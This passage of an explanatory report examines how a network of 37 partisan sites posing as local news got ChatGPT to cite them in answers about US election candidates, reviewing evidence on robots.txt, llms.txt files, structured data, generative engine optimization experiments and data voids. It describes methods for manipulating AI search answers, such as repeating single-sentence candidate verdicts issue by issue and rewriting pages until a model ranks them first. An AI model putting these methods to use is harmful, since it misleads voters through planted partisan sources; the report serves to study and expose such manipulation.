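Google's AI Overviews cited the Times 8,007 times, while Gemini never cited it. Publishers can opt out of Gemini separately, but they can't refuse AI Overviews without leaving Google search. The paper's quality and fame were the same in both cases, so the block is the most likely explanation. The Times also sued OpenAI in 2023, which gives that company another reason to leave it out, but the lawsuit doesn't explain the difference between two Google products.

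BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* came to the opposite conclusion. It found that 82.4% of leading news sites that block OAI-SearchBot still appeared among the study's AI citations. That figure is weak evidence about ChatGPT because it also counts citations by Google's products, to which a rule addressed to OpenAI doesn't apply.

BuzzStream's other main result is harder to explain, because about 70% of the ChatGPT citations it counted went to sites that block OAI-SearchBot. Licenses could account for many of them. The Associated Press blocks every OpenAI crawler but has licensed its stories to the company since 2023, and ElBermawy found that 80% of the AP's AI citations came from ChatGPT. BuzzStream suggests that a chatbot could also take a page's title and a short extract from another company's search results without fetching the page. ChatGPT could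 do this, since it sometimes uses outside search providers.

In a broader count, the *LLM Citation Compliance Report* (2026) checked 24,127 citations from AI companies' developer services and found that 2.1% led to sites that had opted out of the live-search crawler. This doesn't show whether the companies respect opt-outs, because so few sites block search crawlers that the share could be low even if the companies ignored robots.txt completely.

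### How blocked articles can still reach ChatGPT

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well eight AI search tools identified news articles in February 2025 and reported the results in the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave the tools excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Some tools correctly identified articles from publishers that had blocked their crawlers. Perplexity Pro did so for nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to read.

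The finding is sound, but it doesn't prove that the companies ignored robots.txt in each case, because a tool can learn about a blocked article from a page that quotes it or find a copy elsewhere. For example, USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of one of the newspaper's stories on Yahoo News. ChatGPT also answered fewer questions about blocked articles than the other tools did. The researchers ran each query once, and they asked the chatbots to identify excerpts, which is quite different from asking about a candidate.

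A small local paper that blocks OAI-SearchBot may disappear from ChatGPT's answers. Licenses and copies on other sites probably help it less than they help large publishers, which are more likely to have a contract with OpenAI or a story on Yahoo News.

The network would gain most from a newspaper blocking AI crawlers in a small race. In a US House race, ChatGPT can usually use campaign websites, voting records and election guides even if every newspaper in the district blocks it. In a city council race, one local paper may have published the only independent reporting on the candidates. If that paper blocks OAI-SearchBot, the Wolverine State Report could be one of the few sources ChatGPT can find. If the paper has no rules about AI crawlers, ChatGPT can read both, and the network's explicit permission gives it no advantage.

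## Did the llms.txt files and the news labels in the code help?

The llms.txt files and news labels probably didn't help. OpenAI's search crawler rarely fetches llms.txt files, and studies of labels in a page's code have found no clear gain in ChatGPT citations. Most of these studies cover established sites, though, so they don't rule out an effect on new ones.

According to Bot Mutiny, NPR found that every site in the network had an llms.txt file listing its articles in plain text. Alisha Ukani, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites don't have one. *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) supports her claim. For that paper, Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, requested the file from almost 4.9 million addresses and got a text file back from 11.72% of them.

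### What an llms.txt file contains

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed the file in */llms.txt* (2024) as a short guide to help language models use a website. Web pages surround their text with menus, advertisements and code that a program can't always remove cleanly, and many sites are too long for a model to process at once. An llms.txt file avoids both problems by giving the model a brief list of the pages that matter.

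The file uses Markdown, a way of marking headings and links with ordinary characters. Only the title is compulsory. The Harbor Times, one of the invented newspapers above, might publish this:

```
# The Harbor Times

> Local news for the harbor towns.

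## County board race

- [Lopez on rents](/news/lopez-rents.md): Her plan for tenants
- [Candidate guide](/news/guide.md): All three candidates compared

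## Optional

- [Archive](/news/archive.md): Stories from past elections
```

A model that is short of room can skip the links under "Optional".

An llms.txt file is similar to a sitemap, which lists a site's pages so that search engines can find them. But it is meant to be a selection with notes rather than a complete list, and it can include links to other sites. The difference is small on a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, where a list of all 16 stories would serve as either. Unlike the similarly named robots.txt, an llms.txt file doesn't permit or forbid anything.

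In *The /llms.txt file, v2*, published in August 2026, Howard explains that AI agents use the file on demand, when they need information for a task. Coding agents use it most, to navigate software manuals, and in that situation the site has already been chosen. A voter who asks ChatGPT about a House race hasn't named the Kalamazoo Beacon, so ChatGPT has to find the site before its llms.txt file could help.

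### Do AI companies read the files?

Google's guide to its AI search features, published in May 2026, tells site owners that they don't need llms.txt files because Google Search doesn't use them. John Mueller, who advises site owners for Google, had already written in June 2025 that "no AI system currently uses llms.txt", according to webhosting.today (2026).

Google has sent mixed messages about llms.txt. Days after the guide came out, its Chrome team added a check for the file to Lighthouse, a tool for testing websites. Mueller explained that the file was a "temporary crutch" for AI coding tools and had nothing to do with search. That would also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic publish llms.txt files for their own developer manuals. Deda (2025) reviewed the companies' positions in *Does LLMs.txt impact your AI visibility and citations?* and found that OpenAI, which directs publishers to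 robots.txt, had not confirmed that llms.txt affects ranking or citations.

Server logs are better evidence than these statements, because they record each program that fetches a file. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, examined logs from 137,210 domains that use software from Ahrefs, a search marketing company. About 38,000 of them had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests at all in May 2026. The other 3% received about 22,000 requests, including these:

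| Type of program | Requests | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that audit sites for search marketers | 4,776 | 21.7% |
| AI agents, such as coding tools | 2,302 | 10.5% |
| AI training crawlers, such as GPTBot | 1,179 | 5.3% |
| AI assistants, such as ChatGPT-User | 559 | 2.5% |
| AI search crawlers, such as OAI-SearchBot | 233 | 1.1% |

Even these figures may overstate the file's use, because a program can fetch a file without using it. Linehan also found that AI crawlers never requested an llms.txt file from a site that didn't have one. They seem to fetch the file only after a link, an index or a user points them to it.

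In a smaller study, EZY Research added llms.txt files to 83 sites and logged crawler visits for 12 weeks, from 27 April to 19 July 2026, according to the consultancy Something Inc. OpenAI's crawler fetched llms.txt seven times and robots.txt 3,990 times. At those rates, it would have fetched llms.txt about once and robots.txt almost 800 times from the whole network between the network's launch and NPR's tests. The real numbers could be quite different, but only the operator and the sites' host have the logs.

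A single fetch could still matter if the crawler followed the file's links to articles it had not yet found, but links on a home page or in a sitemap can also lead a crawler to those articles. The files are more likely to affect future models, since GPTBot fetches them more often than any other training crawler does. An effect on future models could not have produced the citations in October.

### Do sites with the file get more citations?

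Deda compared almost 300,000 domains and found no relationship between having an llms.txt file and how often AI systems cited a domain. She trained a statistical model to predict citations from several features of each domain. Its predictions improved when she removed llms.txt as a feature, so the feature was probably just noise.

Search Atlas, which sells search marketing software, got a similar result from 13,911 domains on six AI platforms. It scored each domain from 0 to 100 on its visibility in AI answers. On OpenAI's platform, the median was 30.75 for domains with an llms.txt file and 30.38 for those without. The difference across all six platforms was also under half a point, and it changed direction in a smaller sample.

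Domains with well-made llms.txt files did somewhat better, by 1.27 points for the best group. That advantage largely disappeared when Search Atlas compared domains with similar authority, a score based mainly on links from other sites. The comparison is rough, since Search Atlas had authority scores for only 1,041 domains, but the result makes sense because a company with a good website is more likely to make a good llms.txt file.

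Neither study followed sites before and after they added the file, so neither can rule out a small effect. Still, both companies sell advice on getting into AI answers, so finding that the file worked would have helped their business.

### What the news label does

The Beacon's source code labels its articles as "news articles", and the site describes itself as "Reporting on Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan". Such labels are structured data, which is information in a page's code that machines use to identify what the page is. Readers normally don't see it.

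Most sites take their labels from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary created by Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Yandex, and write them in a format called JSON-LD. The Harbor Times could label a story like this:

```
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "NewsArticle",
  "headline": "Lopez sets out plan to lower rents",
  "publisher": {
    "@type": "NewsMediaOrganization",
    "name": "The Harbor Times",
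    "description": "Reporting on the harbor towns"
  }
}
```

The labels can resolve ambiguity, such as whether "Apple" on a page means the fruit or the company. Search engines also use them to decide which pages qualify for special displays, such as a recipe with its cooking time.

A site's owner writes its news labels, and nobody checks them before they go online. A campaign can type "NewsArticle" as easily as a newspaper can. Testing tools can find code errors such as a missing bracket, but they can't detect whether the site has a newsroom. The Beacon's label, honest or not, could have affected ChatGPT's answers only if ChatGPT or its search index used it.

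### Does ChatGPT see the labels?

Mark Williams-Cook, a search consultant, tested this in early 2026 with a page about an invented T-shirt company called Duck Yea. The company's address appeared only in the page's code, in JSON-LD with made-up labels such as "LilyPadAddress" and "puddle". He wrote in Search Engine Journal that ChatGPT and Perplexity both gave the address when he asked for it.

Some marketers took this as proof that chatbots use structured data, but Williams-Cook thinks the chatbots were probably reading the code as ordinary text, because a program that relied on Schema.org's vocabulary should have rejected the labels. He concedes that a system could have tried the labels first, then fallen back on the text.

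Other tests found that the code didn't reach the model at all. searchVIU's *Schema Markup and AI in 2025* tested a page of imaginary products with one price, €8.99, that appeared only in JSON-LD. None of five AI systems found it. The result is clearest for ChatGPT and Gemini, which did read prices in the visible text. Claude's result means little because it found no prices anywhere on the page. Writesonic, a marketing software company, hid 62 codes in different parts of a page, and none of six chatbots reported those in the JSON-LD. The Chancery Lane Project (2026) found JSON-LD on its own site "largely invisible" to AI search tools and got better results from putting the same information in the visible text.

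These results conflict with Williams-Cook's, perhaps because chatbots don't always fetch pages the same way. The Beacon's label wouldn't be very useful under either result, because ChatGPT would either discard the code before it reached the model or read it as text, in which case "NewsArticle" adds little to the newspaper's name and headlines already on the page.

The tests did not cover the earlier stage, when a search program builds its index. OpenAI could use labels then to separate news from other pages, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

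### Do labeled pages get more citations?

Studies of citations avoid that problem because they measure the final result, whichever stage produces it. Their own problem is that successful sites use more labels.

Suppose a large site gets 100 citations per page and labels nine of its ten pages. A small site gets 10 per page and labels one of its ten pages. The labeled pages average 91 citations and the unlabeled ones 19, although the label makes no difference on either site.

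*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) found this pattern in 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. In its larger dataset, about home internet service, labeled pages got 7.5% more citations than unlabeled pages across all websites. Among pages from the same website, labeled pages got 5.3% fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. Labels also didn't seem to help after ChatGPT had retrieved a page. Among pages with the same search rank, labeled pages had slightly lower odds of being cited.

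The results were more favorable on sites that didn't belong to internet providers, the closest match to an outside publisher like the Beacon. Labeled pages there got 11.7% more citations than unlabeled pages on the same site. This is weak evidence, because the estimate passed only two of the researchers' five reliability tests. The researchers also asked commercial questions through the companies' developer services, which may not work like ChatGPT's website.

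Linehan (2026), in *We Tracked 1,885 Pages Adding Schema. AI Citations Barely Moved*, examined pages that added labels between August 2025 and March 2026. Ahrefs matched them with 4,000 unlabeled pages on other domains that had similar numbers of citations, then compared how each group's citations changed over the 30 days before and after. This comparison removes trends that affect all pages. In Google's AI Mode, for instance, citations of the newly labeled pages rose 43%, but citations of the other pages rose almost as much.

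After that adjustment, ChatGPT cited the newly labeled pages 2.2% more and AI Mode cited them 2.4% more. Both differences were too small to distinguish from zero. Citations in Google's AI Overviews fell by 4.6%, possibly for unrelated reasons.

Some evidence does favor labels. The agency Seer Interactive added price details to the labels on one client's pages and saw 12% more visits from OpenAI's programs, while visits to unchanged pages fell 3%. But the test covered a single site and measured visits, not citations. *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval* (Volpini, Raad and colleagues, 2026) found that JSON-LD labels slightly improved the accuracy of answers, by about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers built their own search system and gave it the labels, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT uses such labels. All four researchers work for WordLift,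 which makes software for structured data.

The largest gap in the research concerns new sites like those in the network. Every page in Linehan's study already had at least 100 citations in AI Overviews, and Chen and Koudas compared only pages with at least two citations. Williams-Cook suggests that labels may matter more for new organizations, which search systems have little information about, but says nobody has properly tested this. A label could conceivably have helped the Beacon get into an index in its first weeks, but no published test shows such an effect.

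### The Hanover Institute and the question of intent

The makers' aims are clearer at another site with an llms.txt file, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published more than 100 articles about Israel, antisemitism and Palestine in less than a month. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, the American advertising firm Piro runs the site with Israeli government money. Every headline is a question, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?" The articles have no bylines. 404 Media ran three of them through a detection program, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written.

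Hanover's purpose is fairly clear even without the llms.txt file. Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", which it advertises as a way to shape what AI systems say about a client. It has registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a US law that requires people who do political work for foreign governments to disclose it. Its filings include invoices for $900,000 in April 2026 and $100,000 in June. Each page on the site names Piro in a disclosure at the bottom.

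404 Media gives no example of a chatbot citing Hanover. An advertising firm can charge a lot to try to influence chatbots without showing that it worked.

The network's operator left no such record, so judging its intent depends more on its files, and an llms.txt file by itself is weak evidence of intent. Common Crawl found that software templates produced 68% of the files it collected. The website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%, and it makes one for every site it hosts. Many site owners probably don't know they have one.

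With a single operator, one template could have put the llms.txt file on all 37 sites. The 37 files may therefore reflect only one choice, or a default setting that nobody chose. Only about one site in nine has such a file, so finding it on all 37 would be good evidence of intent if different people had built the sites separately. The same template could have added the news labels.

The explicit permissions in the sites' robots.txt files make it more likely that someone added the llms.txt files deliberately. Anyone who added those permissions on purpose would have had reason to want an llms.txt file too, and marketers were still recommending the file in 2026 even though hardly any AI search crawlers were reading it.

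## How were the articles written and linked to match voters' questions?

The articles gave short, direct answers to questions that voters might ask a chatbot, often about candidates whom few other pages cover. Research on AI search suggests that matching a user's question helps a page get cited, especially when it has little competition. There is much weaker evidence that the question-and-answer layout or the links between the sites help.

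### What the articles look like

Bot Mutiny reports that NPR found many of the articles were written as questions and answers. Johnson described pages full of statements that a local candidate was better on some issue. A sentence such as "Candidate X is the stronger choice" for voters who care about housing would appear hundreds of times across the sites, with taxes or another issue in place of housing.

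Johnson wrote that no human would find the result coherent or compelling. A reader browsing the whole site would notice that the passages about housing and taxes are nearly identical, but the operator doesn't seem to have been writing for that reader. Someone who asks a chatbot about housing never sees the passage about taxes.

Newspapers rarely print such sentences. A Harbor Times story about the invented county board race might name Maria Lopez in the first paragraph, quote a tenant in the fifth and explain Lopez's rent plan in the ninth, then leave readers to decide whether her plan is the best one. A partisan page can put the candidate, the issue and the recommendation in one sentence: "Maria Lopez is the stronger choice for county board if you care about rents."

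The partisan sentence is easier for AI search to find because search systems often score short passages instead of whole pages. The Lopez sentence names the candidate, the office and the issue and gives a verdict, while the newspaper spreads the same information over several passages that may all score poorly.

It is also easier to quote because it makes sense on its own. To get an answer from the newspaper story, a model would have to compare the candidates and infer one.

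ChatGPT doesn't necessarily repeat the verdict, though. When NPR asked about affordability, it credited Sean McCann with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", which is a claim about how much material exists. A site with 16 stories about one candidate makes such a claim more likely to favor him, whatever the merits of his plan.

### Does matching the question earn citations?

Chen and Koudas, cited earlier on news labels, also measured how closely each page matched people's questions, again comparing pages on the same website. They scored each page by its best-matching paragraph. Pages that scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average page and one that beats 84% of the others) got 15.5% more citations across ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The increase was 25.7% on sites not owned by the companies in question, which are the closest equivalent to an outside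 publisher like the Kalamazoo Beacon. For ChatGPT alone, the increase was 9.5%.

A title that closely matched the question made no difference on ChatGPT. The researchers attribute this to ChatGPT rewriting the question before it searches. The wording of the answer therefore probably mattered more to the network than that of its headlines.

The layout doesn't seem to help either. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions got 18.1% more citations across all websites, but popular sites use these blocks more. Compared with other pages on the same website, pages with a block got 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that could easily be chance. An article in ordinary paragraphs would probably have done as well as one in question-and-answer form if it gave the same direct answer.

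Matching largely determines which questions a page gets cited for, but it explains little of how often the page gets cited. When the researchers compared a question that had led to a page's citation with one that hadn't, the first matched the page better 88% of the time. Yet everything they measured about the pages explained only 2.8% of the differences in ChatGPT citations within a website. How often and how high ChatGPT's own search returned a page explained 32%.

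ChatGPT writes new search queries each time, and two runs of the same question on the same day produced queries that overlapped by only 2.7%. A publisher can't predict the exact wording, but covering a candidate issue by issue, as the network did, gives a site more pages that could match it.

Jiang and colleagues found that repeated runs often returned different pages from the same site. How regularly a site turned up predicted citation better (0.71) than how regularly a single page did (0.65), on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Neither study tested whether adding pages causes more citations.

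However, Chen and Koudas also found that among pages with the same search rank, those that compared several products had only about a third of the odds of being cited, while a company's own pages had 1.7 times the odds of others. A candidate's campaign website is the equivalent of a company's own page, so an outside site may have been at a disadvantage where a good campaign site existed. These figures come from questions about internet providers, which Chen and Koudas put to the AI companies' developer services, not to the public chatbots. For ChatGPT, they used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano.

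### What happened when researchers rewrote pages

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is marketers' term for shaping web content so that AI systems find, use and cite it. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the business and cites a forecast that it will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion in 2034. The results of the experiments behind GEO are less impressive.

#### The original study

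Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2023). They took the top five Google results for each question, had a language model rewrite one of them, and asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to answer the question using all five. They tried nine kinds of rewriting, including making the tone more authoritative, simplifying the language, and adding quotations, statistics or references.

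A page's visibility score was the number of words in the sentences that cited it, with later sentences given less weight, divided by the length of the answer. The first sentence of a typical answer counted more than twice as much as the last. An average page scored 19.3 without changes. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Stuffing the page with words from the question lowered the score to 17.7. On Perplexity, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1.

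The study made GEO famous, and marketers still repeat its headline figure of "up to 40%". Its main experiment doesn't show that rewriting helps a page get found, because the rewritten page was always one of the five given to the model. Models and search systems have also changed so much since 2023 that the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

#### A failed replication

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested most of the same methods on about 1,900 queries, including web questions, news and debates. They checked whether a model cited the rewritten page earlier in its answer, rather than counting words. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject gave a statistically significant improvement, and all three involved shopping or video games, not answering questions. None of the methods worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

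Adding statistics, one of the most effective methods in the 2023 study, led the model to cite pages 0.8 places later on average for debate questions. Puerto and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the studies to their different measures, since a model can write more about a page without citing it any earlier.

Moving a page to the front of the model's input without changing its text had a much larger effect. The model then cited it 0.7 places earlier for news questions and 1.5 places earlier for debates. A page's position in the search results therefore seems to matter more than its style. But this was a laboratory test with small models and a fixed set of pages, so it can't show for certain what happens in ChatGPT.

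#### Tests on live chatbots

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), researchers collected pages that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited. They rewrote the pages with an automated system, put the new versions online and told ChatGPT to fetch them. Over 160 queries, ChatGPT cited 48% of the rewritten pages and 39% of the originals under the same instructions. The gain was modest, and the rewritten pages did not make up a larger share of the answers.

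*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six versions of one product page for each. The versions had identical specifications and almost identical prices, but different descriptions and customer reviews. One was the original, and the other five were each rewritten using a different method. The researchers gave chatbots the addresses of all six pages and asked for a ranking. If the rankings were random, each version would come first about 17% of the time.

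| Version of the page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| Rewritten with the CORE method | 76.3% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 2.6% |
| Rewritten with added statistics | 10.0% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| Three other rewriting methods combined | 11.3% | 18.8% | 21.3% | 51.3% |

The CORE method repeatedly ranks competing products with a language model and revises one product's text until that product moves up. This clearly can work, but in the last rounds the researchers used ChatGPT's rankings to improve the pages that hadn't yet won, so the ChatGPT figure partly reflects tuning on the same system that was tested. Claude, which received the text directly instead of opening the web pages, usually ranked the CORE version last.

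Even the winning method's results depended heavily on the order of the links. When the products had equal prices and the researchers shuffled the links, Gemini put the CORE version first for 82.5% of brands, but it did so for only 23.8% and 28.8% in two fixed orders.

Descriptions with added statistics did worse than chance on all four of these systems but better than chance on Kimi, a Chinese model, where they came first for 23.8% of brands. The instructions for adding statistics allowed hypothetical figures, and a checking program flagged all 80 resulting descriptions for numbers that the product's specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". These results give little support to Miller's claim that models mistake "statistical density", among other qualities, for authority.

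Both live tests supplied ChatGPT with the pages, so they show how rewriting a page can affect its answers once it has that page. ChatGPT had to find the 37 sites first. No published experiment seems to have tested the sites' main device, a sentence that calls one candidate the stronger choice and is repeated with a different issue each time. The GEO research makes it plausible that wording influenced some answers, but it doesn't provide a percentage that can be applied to the network.

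### Why local candidates leave data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for searches that return few or no results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) contrasts "basketball", which many people look up and much has been written about, with "underwater basket weaving", which few people look up. Someone who wants to control the results for an obscure search needs only a few pages. Golebiewski and boyd worried that manipulators would notice such gaps and fill them.

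A city council candidate may have only a short campaign page, a line in an election guide and perhaps one newspaper interview, none of which mentions most of the issues a voter could ask about. ChatGPT cited the Wolverine State Report for all five Michigan council candidates in NPR's test.

Some candidates for higher offices have hardly more material online. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) covers 12,977 candidates for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general and mayor between 2023 and 2025. The researchers found campaign websites or social media content for only about two-thirds of the general-election candidates they identified. Some of the others had probably taken their pages down before the researchers looked, but some may never have had any. The dataset doesn't include city council candidates, who are probably even less likely to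 have pages that can be found.

A candidate for the US House usually has more coverage. McCann had a record as a state legislator, his opponent had one in Congress, and both had a reason to publish their views. Still, articles about a challenger compete with fewer other sources than articles about an incumbent, who has years of votes, speeches and press releases.

A well-covered race can also have data voids on specific questions. Many pages might describe McCann while very few compare him with his opponent on the cost of childcare. By covering one issue after another, the network's pages could answer questions that no other site had answered directly.

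#### A local race and a national one

A partisan page on housing policy might rank 15th in ChatGPT's search in a presidential race, where it competes with thousands of articles. In a council race, it might rank first because there is almost nothing else to cite. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those it ranked 11th to 20th. If similar rates held for political questions, the same page would be about 12 times as likely to be cited in the council race.

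The model's training also matters more in the presidential race, because the model has processed a huge amount of text about the candidates before it searches. Chen and Koudas saw a similar contrast between large internet providers and small software companies. Without searching, the model behind ChatGPT named the large providers for 61–72% of the questions about their market, compared with 2–16% for the small companies.

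The search results mattered much more for the small companies. When ChatGPT cited an outside page that named one of them, the odds that its answer would name the company were about 40 times higher, compared with about four times higher for the large providers. These figures are for software companies, but a council candidate who barely appears in the model's training data is probably more like the small vendor than the large provider.

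#### Evidence from Russian propaganda

The best evidence about data voids in politics concerns the Pravda network, the Kremlin-linked group of sites that NewsGuard tested. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in Britain and Switzerland with 13 prompts about the network's claims, and collected 416 answers.

Only 34 answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site. All of them came from very specific prompts, some written by NewsGuard and others written by the researchers to match particular Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Prompts about broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked produced no Pravda citations. Only four of the 34 answers used the Pravda link to support a false claim.

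The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites because better sources are missing. They found little sign of successful "grooming", which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that they enter a model's training or search results. The study is small, and almost all the citations came from Copilot, but the findings fit what happened in Michigan, where obscure questions led to the network's pages.

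Data voids don't rule out manipulation, since somebody can find a gap and fill it on purpose. That is the most likely explanation for the 37 sites, because whoever built them wrote about obscure candidates issue by issue. Voters are also more likely to come across this kind of void, because it's natural to ask a chatbot about a council candidate's housing policy in the weeks before an election, while few people would ask about an invented laboratory in Armenia.

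### Did it help that the sites cited one another?

Johnson reported that the sites in each state cited one another, and called the result a "circular network of local credibility". A search system might have ranked the pages higher because other sites linked to them, or a model might have treated several related pages as independent sources that agreed.

Links from other sites have long helped pages rank in ordinary search engines, which count them as a sort of recommendation. They seem to help much less with ChatGPT. In Chen and Koudas's comparison of pages on the same website, pages with one standard deviation more sites linking to them got 33.7% more citations from Gemini but only 3.7% more from ChatGPT. Among pages that ChatGPT had already retrieved, links made no clear difference to which ones it cited.

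The researchers counted the links after collecting the citations, so some of the links may have resulted from the attention. If links had been the network's main advantage, Gemini would probably have cited it more than ChatGPT did, but in NPR's tests Gemini didn't cite it at all. At most, the links may have helped crawlers discover new pages.

#### Why independence matters

Suppose a claim about a candidate has a 50% chance of being true, and each source that reports on it is right 70% of the time. If three sources independently confirm the claim, the chance that it is true rises to about 93%. If two of the sources copied the third, the chance is only 70%, and a reader or model that mistakes the copies for independent reports will be too confident in the claim.

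No published test shows whether ChatGPT makes this mistake with linked sites. An experiment by Chen and Koudas comes closest. They gave models five products, with descriptions of equal length and an outside article about each, and showed or hid the brand and publisher names. Compared with asking the same question again, showing the brand names changed the top three in the ChatGPT model's ranking about twice as much, and showing the publishers' names changed it only 1.3 times as much.

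If the model gives so little weight to who published an article, it is unlikely to detect that two publishers have the same owner. The network's sites didn't name their owner, so the model couldn't have identified it from the text of a page. A search company could detect the connection from registration records or sentences repeated across the sites, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it checks for this.

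Bot Mutiny's account also mentions no ChatGPT answer that cited two of the sites for the same claim. A single page may have been enough to support a claim, particularly in a data void.

#### The 437 links in the Demos study

Miller describes a larger version of the same tactic in the Demos study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the sanctioned Russian operation. In 3,000 answers, five AI models cited the foundation's content through 437 different links in what he calls a "self-reinforcing ecosystem" of sites. He calls making one source look like many "synthetic laundering".

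The number shows that the material had spread widely and that removing one website would not have removed it from the models' answers. It doesn't show that the models gave a claim more weight when it appeared in several places. It counts different addresses, many of which could belong to the same few sites, and doesn't show how many answers contained more than one. The researchers had also asked about the foundation's own claims, which made them more likely to find pages repeating those claims.

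In a related account of Russian disinformation, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how AI systems that summarize the web can reinforce a false story once enough fringe outlets have spread it. Repeating distinctive terms makes this more likely, because a search for those terms then finds mostly pages that tell the story.

In both Russian cases, the material reached chatbots' answers through many outlets. The American network was much smaller and newer, and it seldom needed many outlets because few other sites covered its subjects. The links between its sites may have mattered more to human visitors, who would see what looked like an endorsement of one local site on another.

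### Did AI write the articles?

AI probably wrote at least some of the articles, but nobody has proved it. VisionHeight inferred this from the batches of articles, but that evidence is weak, since a small team with a template could have kept up the same pace. The repeated sentences don't prove it either, because a simple program can insert a new name and issue into a fixed sentence without any AI.

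Unlike in some other cases, no AI writing instructions or detection results have come out for the 37 sites. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a group that left its instructions for the AI exposed in its sites' code. 404 Media used the detection program Pangram on the Hanover Institute, the Israeli-funded site.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* documents a growing amount of AI-written text in candidates' own material, which campaigns often don't disclose, so such text wouldn't set the network apart from ordinary politics either.

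#### What AI does to the cost

The network's cost is not public, but the writing may have cost very little. If VisionHeight's 460 pages averaged 600 words, they would total 276,000 words, or about 370,000 tokens. Even at $50 per million tokens, generating them with AI would cost less than $20. A person writing four such articles a day from scratch would need 115 working days. Checking the AI's work would add to the cost, although the repetitive text suggests that nobody spent long editing it.

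Earlier networks of partisan local sites had much larger budgets. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that nonprofits and political committees spent $14 million on the Metric Media network in 2021 and 2022. That is roughly $11,700 for each of its about 1,200 sites. The comparison is loose because the money paid for more than writing, and Metric Media also had to attract human readers, partly through Facebook ads.

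Perhaps a few dozen people will ever ask a chatbot about a council candidate's position on parking, too few to justify paying a writer. But if a page costs a few cents, it is worth producing one for every candidate and issue, even in the smallest races.

Opponents could do the same at the same low cost. In shopping and video game searches, Puerto and colleagues found that the benefit of a rewriting method shrank steadily as more competing pages adopted it, and fell towards zero when all of them did. The network's Democrats may have gained because few others were using the method. If both parties filled the same gaps, neither could count on ChatGPT finding only its own pages, but voters would still get their answers from partisan pages.

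## How often did ChatGPT and other AI tools cite the sites?

ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its 37 answers to NPR's questions. Gemini and Google search showed none of the sites in the same test. VisionHeight found at least one citation of the network in Perplexity. Voters probably saw the sites much less often than NPR did, because NPR's questions seem to have focused on races the network covered.

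These are all the published results:

| Tool | Tester | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | NPR | 22–23 October | Cited the network in 19 of 37 answers |
| Gemini | NPR | 22–23 October | Cited none of the sites and declined 7 of 37 questions |
| Google search | NPR | 22–23 October | None of the sites on the first page of results or in the AI Overview |
| Google search | VisionHeight | Early October | At least one site on the first page |
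| Perplexity | VisionHeight | By 15 October | Cited the Tarheel State Report as the first source for an answer |

### NPR's 37 questions

NPR asked each tool each question only once, on 22 or 23 October. By then, VisionHeight's blog post was more than a week old, so the companies had had a chance to react to it.

According to Bot Mutiny, 17 of the 19 ChatGPT answers cited a site posing as a local news outlet, and the other two cited state-level sites. So no answer relied only on an opinion site that openly endorses a single House candidate. Each of the ten House candidates had one site of each kind, so ChatGPT seems to have been much more likely to cite the ones that looked like news. The test can't explain why, because the two kinds of site may also have differed in how many pages they had or how closely those pages matched NPR's questions.

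ChatGPT cited the Wolverine State Report for all five Michigan city council candidates. That seems inconsistent with these counts, because the Report is a state-level site and only two of the 19 answers cited a state-level site. NPR may have asked about several council candidates in one question, or the council questions may not have been among the 37 questions.

The second explanation seems more likely, because Bot Mutiny applies the "about half" figure to answers about competitive House races. If NPR asked five council questions in addition to the 37, ChatGPT cited the network in 24 of 42 answers, or 57%. The overall share would hardly change, but the council result would be separate evidence that ChatGPT relied on the network in very small races.

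### The Kalamazoo Beacon

In the fullest example, ChatGPT was asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District "care about affordability". It put Sean McCann first for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon.

After telling OpenAI about the network and receiving a reply, NPR ran apparently the same query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, but only some of the answers still said that McCann had the most detailed plan.

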